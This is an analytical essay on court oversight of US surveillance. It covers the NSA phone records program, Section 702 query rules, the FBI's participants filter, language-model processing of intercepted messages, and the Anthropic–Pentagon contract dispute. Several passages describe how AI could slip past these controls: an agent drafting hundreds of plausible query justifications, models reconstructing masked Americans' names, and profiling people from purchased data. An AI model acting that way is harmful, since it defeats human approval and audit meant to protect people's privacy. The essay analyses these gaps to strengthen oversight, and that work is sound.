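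The NSA explained that some staff thought the court's rules applied only to "archived" data, not to records on their way into the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and under that reading could have made the rules optional. The agency also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. That explanation is easier to believe, and it is a warning for any court that supervises complicated software, because the agency may misinform the judge when nobody there understands the software well enough to answer correctly.

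The Board saw no evidence of bad faith. The NSA reviewed all 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the phone records and found that none came from searching an unapproved number. But the violations had gone on for more than two years under a judge's supervision, and the court learned of them only because the government reported them. Walton concluded that the rules, a critical part of the program, had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

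Walton still let the NSA keep collecting the records. Nearly all of them concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating, which he said would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. He also no longer trusted that the government was doing its utmost to obey the court. But officials had sworn that the program was vital to national security, and a judge without intelligence expertise could not easily contradict them. They cited the 275 reports and three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened as evidence of its value. Walton barred NSA analysts from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission for each request, except when someone's life was in imminent danger.

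The Board later reviewed the program, with access to classified material, and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

In September 2009, after the NSA had reviewed its systems and proposed more detailed rules, Walton let its officials approve searches again. Two years later, another judge, John Bates, learned that the NSA had misdescribed part of its collection under Section 702, so the court had approved a program that differed from the one the NSA was running. Bates complained in an October 2011 opinion that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about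 the scope of a major collection program.

### The leak and the 2015 ruling

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published an order from the surveillance court requiring Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued six days later. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had dismissed a different surveillance case because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government was monitoring them. The leaked order gave the ACLU the proof it needed that the government had its records.

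The plaintiffs lost at first, when Judge William Pauley dismissed the case in December 2013. He relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision which held that the Constitution does not protect the numbers people dial. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, Pauley also emphasised that access to the records was limited and that the records were important in preventing terrorism.

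In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that decision and held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors use to demand documents and which often sweep in irrelevant material. In one case, a court had upheld a demand for all Western Union money order applications over $1,000 from one Kansas City agent for more than two years, although it covered hundreds of innocent people. The judges replied that even this demand had limits, whereas the phone orders covered every call, including future ones. They noted that their court had once narrowed a subpoena for the contents of three filing cabinets because it had no limit on subject or date.

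The judges also pointed out that a record has to be relevant to a particular investigation, but the government had not named one to which everyone's phone calls were relevant. Its applications instead listed several terrorist organisations and declared all the records relevant to the investigations of all of them. Congress had barred the use of Section 215 even for "threat assessments", which the FBI can open without specific facts. The judges thought the phone program was further from a real investigation than a threat assessment is, because the NSA gathered the records before it had any inquiry in mind.

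The Board had reached the same conclusion about Section 215 in January 2014. Supporters of the program argued that Congress had accepted the court's interpretation by extending the law twice during the program. The Board answered that an extension cannot change a statute's plain meaning, and that voters cannot hold their representatives responsible for a choice they cannot know about.

The appeals court in *ACLU v. Clapper* did not decide whether the program was constitutional, so Congress could overrule the decision by changing the statute, as Judge Sack noted in a separate opinion. The judges also did not order the NSA to stop the program, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. On 2 June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk program that November. The phone companies kept their own records, and to obtain them the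 government needed a surveillance court order based on a specific term, such as a phone number.

Nine years had passed since Howard's order, and the court had renewed the program 41 times. A judge ruling on a single wiretap compares the facts about one person with a fairly clear legal test, but one ruling on a new kind of program may have to decide how far the law extends, after hearing only from the agency that wants the power. Former judges of the court told the Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual requests, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programs. The 2015 act's system of amici, or outside advisers, was a partial response.

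Under an AI law, an agency might ask for yearly approval to run a model over all the data it holds, arguing that the model will pick out the relevant parts. A judge who accepted the 2006 argument about phone records would have trouble refusing. Congress could reduce the risk by listing the uses it allows and requiring judges to refuse any others until Congress has voted on them.

### Approving one phone number at a time

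The court also tried a narrower form of approval, with judges ruling on individual searches of the same database. Walton's order had required this for six months in 2009 in response to the violations. In January 2014 President Barack Obama proposed it again, this time as a reform, and the court agreed on 5 February.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting the Government's Motion to Amend the Court's Primary Order* (2014) kept the standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion for searching the phone records, but had a judge rather than the NSA decide whether a phone number met it. An approval lasted 180 days if the NSA reasonably believed that a U.S. person used the number, and a year otherwise. In an emergency the NSA's director could authorise a search and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge then found too little suspicion, the court could order the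 NSA to destroy the results and recall any reports based on them.

The court hesitated before taking on this work. Under FISA, executive officials normally apply the rules that judges approve, and the government could not force the court to do it for them. But the judge found that nothing in the statute barred it and thought the task resembled deciding whether there is probable cause for a wiretap. The court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the phone records, but the judge wrote that the usual reason for having a neutral judge could "plausibly" apply to searches of them.

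The order also cut contact chaining from three steps to two. If every number is in contact with 100 others and none of them overlap, one approved number leads to 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Real contacts overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but removing the third step may have protected more people than the judge's review did. The judge assessed only the starting number, so people whose numbers were added through a chain of calls had no separate review. A protest organiser's friends would have none either if an AI law required approval only for the organiser's name.

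The NSA approved 423 numbers or other search terms in 2013, when it still made the decision itself (emptywheel, 2015). The court approved 161 in 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding use of National Security Authorities* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2016) reported 56 for 2015, a figure that also covers the first month of the new system.

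The 62 percent fall from 2013 to 2014 may mean that the NSA dropped its weaker requests once a judge had to read them. The fall is not strong evidence of this, because the Boston Marathon bombing also happened in 2013. The official reports don't include the number of refusals. The NSA could also search for a phone number without a new ruling if the court had already approved a wiretap of it in a case about one of the listed terrorist groups.

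The 2014 total equals about three approvals a week. The court had agreed to do the work only if the number of search terms stayed fairly close to its existing level.

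## How the court has supervised searches and automated tools under Section 702

The surveillance court's judges approve general rules once a year for searching the messages that agencies collect under Section 702, and officials decide on each search. The judges once approved individual searches of the phone archive, even though phone numbers reveal far less than messages. Judges and auditors can check only the searches that the agencies' software has recorded. In February 2025 the court learned that an FBI tool had let agents pull up Americans' messages without properly counting this as a search.

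### From yearly approval to a single search

Each of the government's yearly certifications covers a category of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism, and comes with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures govern whom the agencies may spy on, minimization procedures govern what they may keep and share, and querying procedures govern how they may search what they have collected. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the judges review both these rules and the agencies' record of following them. In February 2025, the court refused the drug-trafficking certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out FISA's stricter test for information about Americans.

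Suppose an arms dealer abroad uses an American email service. An NSA analyst writes down why the dealer is probably a foreigner outside the United States who has useful information. The government then orders the email company to hand over the dealer's messages, and no judge sees the dealer's name. If a shipping clerk in Ohio has written to the dealer, the government gets those messages too, although it would need an individual court order to target the clerk.

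Only the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center may hold the raw messages. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, which were about 3 percent of all targets in 2025. An analyst who searches the messages must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid pulling up unrelated material. Further rules apply to a "U.S. person query", which uses a U.S. person's name, phone number, email address or other identifier. The agencies must record each such identifier they use.

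Judges disagree about whether the Constitution requires more than this. The surveillance court has repeatedly held that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends that view on the ground that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully owns. But in 2019 a federal appeals court in New York decided in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that a query for an American's messages must itself be reasonable. In February 2025 a district judge in the same case became the first to hold that such a query can require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was on appeal again in March 2026.

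### Improper searches and the rules that followed

FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches in the early 2020s, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* recounts that FBI staff looked up political donors and people arrested during protests, and that the court called the violations "persistent and widespread". In November 2026, more than two dozen advocacy groups wrote to Congress that the government had used Section 702 to spy on members of Congress, their staff, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

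Many of the violations happened because FBI staff misapplied the querying standard. FBI systems had also included Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff could easily search Americans' messages without meaning to. The court had approved the standard every year, but no judge saw individual searches in advance.

The judges kept renewing the program while pressing the FBI to change. In 2021 and 2022, partly in response to the court's orders, the bureau altered its systems and began requiring approval in advance for certain "sensitive" queries, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. In 2024 Congress wrote many of the bureau's internal rules into law and added others:

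- FBI staff must write a justification for every U.S. person query and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer before running it.
- They must deliberately choose to include Section 702 data in a search.
- An FBI lawyer must approve any "batch job", which runs many queries at once.
- The Justice Department must audit every U.S. person query within 180 days.
- The FBI may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet its duty to disclose evidence in litigation or to prevent death or serious injury.

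This is pre-approval without a judge, and it gives some idea of what such a rule can achieve when the person approving the search works for the same agency as the person running it.

| Year | U.S. person terms the FBI used in queries |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI's count of different search terms fell by 94 percent from 2022 to 2025, although it rose by about a third in the last year of that period. Each year runs from December to November. An email address that agents search fifty times counts once, while a person with ten phone numbers and addresses can count ten times.

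The 2024 rules probably deterred many unnecessary searches, but they may also have deterred useful ones. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lists paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for mistakes among the reasons for the decline in searches. It also describes threats to human life that the government averted partly through U.S. person queries. The number of searches alone doesn't show how many useful ones were never made.

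The searches that remain appear to follow the rules much more often. The Board's staff give a compliance rate of 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) says the Justice Department's inspector general reported 98.6 percent the following year and found that most of the remaining violations were administrative errors, such as typos. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (25 March 2026), gives 98.9 percent. At that rate, about 80 of the FBI's 7,413 queries in 2025 would have broken the rules.

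These figures come from inside the executive branch. The Board is meant to be more independent, but it published its 2026 review without the three members it needs for a quorum, so the findings are its staff's. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the problem. The inspector general declined to conclude that the FBI's troubles were entirely over.

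The FBI made 839 "sensitive" queries in 2025, up from 227 in 2024. These concern political, media or religious organisations, or people prominent in them. They made up about 4 percent of the FBI's total in 2024 and 11 percent in 2025, if both figures count queries in the same way. An agent might search for a politician's email address because foreign hackers were attacking it, so the increase does not prove that agents were spying on opponents. But the same category would cover a search intended to find out which journalists were talking to an administration's critics.

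Alex Joel has proposed that the court approve sensitive queries. At the 2025 rate, its judges would review about 16 requests a week, on top of about five surveillance applications. The work looks manageable if most requests are short, but the number of sensitive queries nearly quadrupled in one year, and requests to use an AI system could grow faster.

Searches to meet the duty to disclose evidence rose even more steeply, from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours a warrant requirement, told The American Prospect (2026) that either the FBI had become much more diligent about defendants' rights or agents were misusing the exception. ODNI attributes the rise to year-to-year variation in the number and type of prosecutions.

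### The participants filter

An agent investigating the arms dealer might search for the dealer's email address and get 5,000 messages. The FBI's "participants filter" then listed the people who had exchanged messages with the dealer, and the agent could select the clerk in Ohio to see only the clerk's messages, perhaps 60 of them. If the agent had typed the clerk's address into the search box, the 2024 rules would have required a written justification, approval and an audit. The FBI did not apply those rules to selections from the list.

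The FBI had an argument for treating the filter differently from a typed query. The agent had already lawfully retrieved all 5,000 messages and could have scrolled through them to find the clerk's. Filtering also protected the privacy of everyone else on the list. And a typed query searches all the Section 702 data the FBI holds, while the filter returned only the clerk's messages with one target.

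Few agents would read 5,000 messages to find 60, but the filter let an agent single out an American in seconds. The agent could have searched for the dealer mainly to reach the clerk. The legal definition of a query covers using "one or more terms" to retrieve stored messages, and choosing a name from a menu serves the same purpose as typing it. The filter's narrower reach may justify a quicker approval, but it doesn't justify the FBI keeping the search out of the audits.

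The tool came to light in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center. The Justice Department told the court about it in February 2025, and the FBI switched it off the next month, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED. The FBI later restored it after the department approved changes. The FBI's systems now treat each use as several separate queries, subject to the usual record-keeping and restrictions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a legal blog.

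The discovery makes the earlier statistics less reassuring. The 2024 total of 5,518 leaves out searches made through the filter, and Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the true number may be much higher. Unrecorded searches also distort the compliance rate, because auditors never see them. The government has not published a count of these searches, but if agents made a hypothetical 1,000 without approval, in addition to 7,413 recorded queries with 98.9 percent compliance, the real rate would be 87 percent.

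### The secret ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the Section 702 program for another year and objected to filtering tools that let analysts narrow their results to particular people. The ruling was still secret on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news article by the anoni.net community. Accounts of its contents come from journalists and senators, and outsiders cannot check them against the text.

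The New York Times first reported the ruling on 9 April, using unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to members of Congress. According to passages quoted in The American Prospect, the Times reported that the court had told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on queries for Americans' information. The court reportedly found that narrowing results to one American's messages counted as a search of that person. WIRED reported in October that the filters had let analysts reach such messages without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises both reports. Laperruque (2026) writes in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had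 all used such tools.

The public still does not know how many Americans' messages analysts reached this way, how closely the tools resemble the FBI's original filter, or how long the agencies have to rebuild them. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in April that the court had found "major compliance problems". The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing, but nobody has announced the outcome.

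Federal law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to release the ruling or an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for it by 15 May. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling while it sought to renew the program, and demanded an explanation by 6 November. Officials continued to cite the compliance rate after the ruling. The fact sheet giving 98.9 percent appeared eight days later, and WIRED found that none of seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections.

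If the reports are accurate, the judges looked at how the tools worked and decided that a whole class of actions needed approval. The FBI's own approval system could not do this, because supervisors can refuse only the searches submitted to them, and agents did not submit these. But the court then let the collection continue, much as Judge Walton did with the phone records in 2009. The Justice Department had told the court about the FBI's original filter only after agents had used it.

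### Automated processing that is not a query

The filters worked on messages that an analyst had already retrieved. The court has also had to decide what software may do with stored messages before anyone searches them.

In 2023 the court approved new NSA rules that separate "processing" from querying. Processing covers "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the collected messages. It does not cover showing them to a person, or using them in an investigation or analysis without a person's involvement. The court also approved a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from the larger store, though analysts still need a proper query to see their contents. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive. An analyst must choose to use it when submitting a query, and it returns only material related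 to the query's terms.

The government has blacked out most of the technical details. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, makes an informed guess that the systems resemble a search engine equipped with a large language model. An ordinary search engine keeps a list of words and the documents that contain them. With a language model, the software can also find documents by meaning, because it converts every document into a set of numbers that represents its meaning before anyone searches. A search for "weapons shipment" can then find a message about "the parts our friends are waiting for".

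The judges reasoned that a query involves retrieving information, and that the risk to privacy arises when someone inspects or uses what the query retrieves. Organising messages inside a database therefore intrudes very little, and may even protect privacy if analysts then search a smaller set with fewer Americans in it. The court recognised that software can also cause harm without human involvement, for example by putting an American on a no-fly list. Software that used the messages in this way would be performing a query and would have to follow the querying rules.

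The Texas Law Review note develops this reasoning into a general test, which it calls human observability. Under this test, information is inert while it stays inside an automated system, however much the system processes it. Full legal protection should apply once the system shows the information to a person or takes an action that people can observe. For example, an American's placement on the no-fly list is observable even if no official read the messages that led to it. The test is practical because a judge needs to understand only what goes into a model and what comes out, not how it works internally.

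The test is weak because a model can do most of an investigation before anything becomes observable. Suppose the software labels every American in the database by how likely they are to organise protests. Nobody sees the labels, so the test calls for no scrutiny yet. When an analyst asks for the ten highest scores, only those ten people become observable, although the system has assessed everyone and the important decisions about what counts as organising came at the labelling stage. The NSA's definition of processing includes labelling. The court would presumably treat the analyst's request as a query, but it would also need to review the labels, which could determine who appears in the results.

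The note also concludes that AI systems probably cannot run queries themselves, because someone must give a factual reason for each query before seeing the data. This requirement is a weak barrier, because an AI agent with access to an FBI case file could write a plausible reason from the file without seeing the Section 702 data. It could write several hundred in an afternoon, and a supervisor who had to approve them all would have little time for each.

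### Whether a prompt is a query

A prompt that makes a model retrieve stored messages and report on them fits the legal definition of a query. It is harder to say whether the prompt is a U.S. person query, and the FBI's strictest rules depend on that. Just Security points out that those rules assume somebody will type an American's name, email address or other identifier, whereas a language model matches on meaning. If asked who is organising a protest, the model can find a person who never used the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name.

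| Prompt | Does the analyst type an American's identifier? | Result if only typed identifiers count |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise everything this named clerk in Ohio has written | Yes | The FBI must approve, record and audit the query |
| Which of the arms dealer's contacts are Americans, and what do they want? | No | The prompt counts as a search for the dealer, though the answer singles out Americans |
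| Who is organising the protest? | No | The analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, but no special approval |
| Investigate the dealer's network and follow up any leads | No, but the model may enter many | It is unclear who must justify the searches the model devises |

The reported March ruling would probably change the answer for the prompt about the dealer's contacts. If using a menu to narrow results to one American is a search of that person, using a sentence to do it should be too. In 2023, the court reasoned that it made no difference whether a person or an algorithm inspected the messages, so each search that the model runs on an American's name during the open-ended investigation should need its own justification. Both conclusions are inferences from decisions about other tools. If the court has ruled on language models, the government has kept that analysis classified.

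The protest prompt is the hardest to fit into the present rules. Goitein told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine a query to include any search meant to access or locate information about a U.S. person, however the agency retrieves it. That would cover the protest prompt if the analyst expected to find Americans. But an analyst could claim to be looking for foreign agitators, and an auditor would have trouble proving otherwise. A rule could instead apply to the answer, requiring the system to withhold any American's name until someone had approved its release. The system would then have to recognise which people are Americans, and it would sometimes be wrong.

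Language models can also weaken the rules that apply after a search. Intelligence reports normally replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and a reader who wants the name must make a formal request, which leaves a record. Just Security warns that a model given several such reports may work out the name without a request or any obvious record. Agencies must also delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless an official decides that it has intelligence value. A model could draft those justifications in bulk, leaving the official to sign them.

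### A log that a judge could check

The existing record of U.S. person terms would miss most of the prompts in the table. To check how an agency had used a language model, a judge's staff would need a fuller log of each session:

1. the analyst's name, the exact prompt and the written reason, saved before the model runs;
2. the version of the model and any standing instructions the agency had given it;
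3. every search the model ran, including those it devised itself;
4. every message it retrieved, whether or not it showed the message to the analyst;
5. the answer, with each American it identifies marked;
6. the analyst's later steps, such as follow-up prompts, filters and exports.

A record of what the model retrieved and displayed is better evidence than a second run of the prompt or the model's account of how it reached its answer. The staff could not rely on either of those, because a second run may produce a different answer and researchers have no dependable way to check the model's account against its internal reasoning.

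Auditors could have exposed the participants filter much earlier with a simple check: listing the Americans whose messages agents had singled out on their screens and comparing that list with the approved queries. The FBI would then have had to explain any name that didn't appear in an approved query. It audited the approved queries instead, so it tested compliance only in cases where agents knew the rules applied.

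If the log stored full copies of the messages, it would become another database of Americans' communications, already sorted by who had attracted the government's interest. It could instead store only reference numbers for messages in the original database. The agency would then have to keep those messages until the audit ended, even if its minimization rules would otherwise require it to delete them.

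### The lapse of Section 702 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 218 votes to 198, after Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence. The program continued because a transition clause keeps any order or directive already in force valid until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court's March approval lasts a year, so the Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

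Congress had set an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the program, but the court's approval gave the agencies nine more months. During that time the court keeps its power to oversee the program, and companies must still obey the government's directives or challenge them before the court. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Clayton still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to help. An AI law with the same kind of transition clause could leave a system running for most of a year after Congress had let the authority for it lapse.

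The House passed a renewal of Section 702 in April that would have run until April 2029 and required FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve U.S. person queries. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Supporters then hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met in January. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Advocacy groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants for Americans' messages. President Trump said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

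If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. It had nearly 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, more than 1,300 for every surveillance application the court received that year. The agencies would have to drop most of them or find another way to collect their messages. They already collect communications overseas under Executive Order 12333, which involves no judge. In June the chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft another executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

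## Uses of AI that no judge now reviews, and the 2026 proposals to change that

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, and Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited it. Their answer depends on defining surveillance narrowly. An agency can buy an American's location history, combine it with government files and have a model write a profile, often without a judge approving any of these steps.

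### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

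Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to the Pentagon. The company believed that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for it. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

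The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company setting the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

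In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. That is a reasonable objection to leaving the matter to Anthropic. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the next supplier may not care about surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, also objects to the arrangement. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards and leaving Americans dependent on closed-door contract talks.

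Anthropic's limit on surveillance was also hard to enforce. The company could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it. Software in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Without a leak, only the government could have caught an analyst who broke the limit.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its technology. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise government systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

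Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to the company. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the judges did not require malice. They attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its speech.

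Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

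Neither case will settle what the government may do with Americans' data. But if the September ruling stands, companies will have a strong reason not to ask for stricter limits than the law sets.

### What a "lawful use" contract allows

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. In May the Pentagon announced deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and four other companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Such a clause adds no limits beyond those in law. If Congress bans a practice, the Pentagon may no longer use the contractor's model for it, but until then the contractor has agreed to whatever the law permits.

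OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. How much the ban covers depends on how the contract defines "mass domestic surveillance." If the definition relies on existing law, the ban forbids only what was already illegal, but if it names a practice, such as profiling Americans from purchased data, the ban can apply even when no law addresses that practice.

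The Pentagon does not count its large purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, and the government does not count foreign intelligence programs that also collect Americans' messages. Officials can therefore truthfully say that, by their own definition, they do not conduct mass surveillance of Americans, even while they hold movement records for a large number of them.

### Buying data, combining files and watching the street

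The analyst in the protest example wants to know where the organisers have been. A phone company would normally demand a warrant before handing over the organisers' location history. But many phone apps also record location, and data brokers collect and sell those records. The analyst's agency can buy them without a warrant, court order or subpoena.

Just Security describes several purchases of data by the military. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic. The database grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's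 browsing history and the contents of their messages.

In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares this to a police officer paying a landlord to get into a tenant's apartment. The comparison is not exact, because app users have usually accepted terms that let the company share their data, while a tenant has not agreed to let the landlord sell entry. But few users read those terms, and even fewer would expect a military command to buy their data.

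The analyst can also use files the government already has. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about Americans, but it has many exceptions, which agencies can use without a judge's approval. Agencies combined databases long before language models existed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, used a Palantir tool to link government and commercial records and find previously unknown connections between people.

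Those older tools mostly matched identifiers, such as a name or phone number that appeared in two databases. A language model can also work from the content and style of what someone wrote. In recent studies, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymized interviews. Models can infer a person's politics from text that never mentions politics. An analyst could therefore start with an opinion and ask a model to find everyone who seems to hold it.

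The results will sometimes be wrong. One study found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. An analyst may still trust the output, especially if ignoring a correct warning would hurt the analyst's career more than acting on a false one. A person the model mistakenly links to a violent group could end up on a watchlist without ever learning why.

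Finally, the agency can watch public places. Police generally need no warrant to observe what any passer-by could see. That rule made more sense when following someone for a month took a team of officers. One company, Flock, has 120,000 cameras on American roads, according to Mother Jones. An AI system that could search their records might reconstruct a month of someone's driving in minutes. Several cities voted in November 2026 to remove the cameras or to require public approval before installing them.

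Some internal rules apply to purchased data. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial information, which may include written justifications and restricted access. But each agency decides whether a dataset is sensitive and which protections it needs. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI requires respect for civil liberties but doesn't explain how agencies should ensure it. An agency that wanted to profile protesters would therefore decide for itself how to interpret both the policy and the memorandum.

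During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and antiwar groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. With AI, a similar program today would need far fewer people.

### Carpenter, Chatrie and the meaning of a search

The Fourth Amendment's protection usually depends on whether officials have conducted a "search", which includes intruding on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. For decades courts held that people lost that protection for information they gave to a bank or phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, ruling that police needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

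The Court left open whether a shorter period would count. That question came up in the case of a man who robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. Police used a "geofence" warrant to get location data from Google. This kind of warrant lets police get data on the phones that were in a given place at a given time, without naming a suspect as an ordinary warrant does.

On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired Okello Chatrie's location data, because people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private. The data covered only a few hours, while the earlier *Carpenter* case concerned days of records, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a new technology "should not transform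 what individuals had reasonably thought they could withhold", CyberScoop reports.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant itself was valid back to the appeals court, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The answer could affect AI searches that begin without a suspect, because asking a model who attended a protest is much like asking Google whose phones were near a bank. Some requests to search a crowd might be unlawful even with a judge's approval if courts find geofence warrants too broad. If courts accept these warrants, a judge could authorise a search covering thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

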